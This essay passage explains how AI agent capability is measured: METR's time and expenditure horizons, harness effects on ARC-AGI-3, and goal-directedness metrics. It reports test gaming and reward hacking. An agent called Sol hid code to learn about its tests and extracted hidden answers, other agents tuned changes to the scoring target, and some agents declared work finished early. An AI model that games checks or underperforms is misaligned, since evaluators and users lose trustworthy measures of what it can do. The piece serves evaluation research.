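| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

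The way cheating is scored can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a long task. It solves the task honestly in 6, fails honestly in 4, and cheats its way to a passing result in 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if we discard the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. In Sol's case, discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

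The automatic scorer ranks every passing result above every failing one. METR's standard method ranks a pass achieved by forbidden means the same as a failure. Applied to the same outcomes, the two orderings give time horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20.

METR's ordering is clearly better for someone who wants software that works. Someone worried about an agent getting around restrictions might prefer to count the cheating, since it shows something the agent can do. But the 270-hour figure doesn't measure that ability either, because the human times are for solving the tasks honestly. A person who found the leaked answer to a 100-hour task might need only ten minutes to copy it.

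The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is also flawed because it counts cheating attempts as failures, even though Sol may have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. It therefore reflects both Sol's capability and its tendency to follow rules. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also influence how often a model cheats. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

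### Expenditure horizons

A time horizon also does not specify how much an agent may spend. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gives better value, and above it the human does.

Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 1.2% with its first $1,000 of spending and then finds no further speedup, while human labor costs $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Human labor would cost $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, even though it stopped improving the program at $1,000.

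This method compares two curves of results against spending, much as Hanson wanted, instead of dividing one total by another. It also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares optimization to picking apples. If an agent can reach only certain kinds of apple, its first run leaves none of them for the second, although a human could still reach other kinds.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

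To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. An AI model that estimated the effort behind every contribution gave a lower figure, but it also underestimated the hours the two contributors reported. After correcting for this, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

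The estimate leaves out the work behind published research that contributors borrowed. Contributors also may not remember accurately how much time they spent, and one reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking over a year that he couldn't assign to any single record.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and had them start from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found none when it reran their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%, which is equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

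These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labor:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human improvements are cheap, even the ranking of the two models changes. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on each run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that Opus would have found nothing more with the extra money.

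The comparison isn't quite even, since the human figure covers only labor while the agents' costs include computer time, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR argues that a more economical setup wouldn't change the horizons dramatically, and Opus's results support this. Even if Opus had found its entire 1.5% at no cost, a human would still have matched it with $3,750, so its horizon couldn't exceed that amount without further discoveries.

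The scoring problem from the cheating case appears here in a milder form. Some of the agents' changes stopped training as soon as the model reached the required accuracy, or relied on settings tuned too closely to that target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for other models.

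Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for skill, as with the village idiot who is told a password. In earlier runs that began from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled and applied improvements that people had made after that record. METR excluded those runs from its results. It started later runs from a recent record and checked that no model could name the records that followed.

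An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's returns fall off faster than the human's. Once an agent outperforms people at every budget, their performance curves no longer cross. METR suggests then describing the agent by its cost for each 1% improvement, as METR now does for people.

### Where the agent ends and its equipment begins

All of these tests run a model inside a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change a score as much as changing the model.

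ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number humans need. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one about $26,000.

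In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations so they don't run out of room. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

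OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material. Without those settings, Sol had to work out the game again at every move from a record of past moves and brief notes.

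The two harnesses tested the same agent with different equipment if the agent is just the trained network, but the standard harness removed part of the agent if the agent is the whole system people use. OpenAI has a good case for the second view on memory, because it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. Taking that away seems more like damaging a player's memory than confiscating a tool. ARC Prize answers that a future artificial general intelligence ought to solve the games with only the notes it keeps, and that one simple harness allows fair comparisons between companies. However, a shared harness can still suit some models better than others if they were trained to work in different ways.

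Other tools are more clearly separate from the agent. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human standard did not have them.

Much of the confusion comes from comparing scores across harnesses. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55. Strands Agents, a company reporting on its own harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, against an official score of 30.16%. If the company is right, several combinations of model and harness now score too close to the maximum for the games to distinguish between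 them.

### Separating ability from its use

A perfect harness would still show only what an agent does, and an agent can be able to reach a goal without trying very hard. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of how well a goal explains behavior, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two predictions of what an agent will do. One treats all its options as equally likely, and the other assumes that it favors options with higher utility. For a single choice among *n* options, the measure in bits is

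$$\max_{\beta}\ \sum_{d}\pi(d)\,\log_2\big(n\,\pi_\beta(d)\big)$$

Here π(*d*) is the probability that the agent chooses option *d*. The prediction π<sub>β</sub>(*d*) is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the option's utility. We choose the β that predicts the agent best, so doubling all the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged. This avoids the problem with units that affected the parameter *k* in the railway junction model.

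Suppose one of four buttons gives a reward. An agent that always presses that button scores 2 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, and one that presses it 90% of the time scores about 1.4. An agent that chooses at random scores 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish an agent that doesn't care about the reward from one that can't work out which button gives it.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities toward a goal it has been given. Their models had to stack blocks in a simulated world, which involved gathering information, working out a plan and carrying it out. The researchers tested these abilities separately on smaller tasks, then estimated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully.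 Goal-directedness is the share of the possible gain over random behavior that the model achieves:

$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result its abilities allow}-\text{random result}}$$

If random stacking produces a tower of 10 units, and a model capable of building one of 18 units builds one of 14, the model's goal-directedness is 0.5. A less capable model that can reach only 12 units, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

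Most of the tested models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task and differed from its performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. But the method relies on the models using their full abilities on the smaller tasks. If a model underuses its abilities there too, the method will underestimate them and overstate its goal-directedness.

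The same gap between ability and effort affects tests not designed to study it. In the NanoGPT experiment, METR found that agents often declared the job finished before trying very hard, so its harness kept prompting them to continue until they had used a large allowance of text. Without those prompts, an agent that stopped early would have scored the same as one that had run out of ideas.
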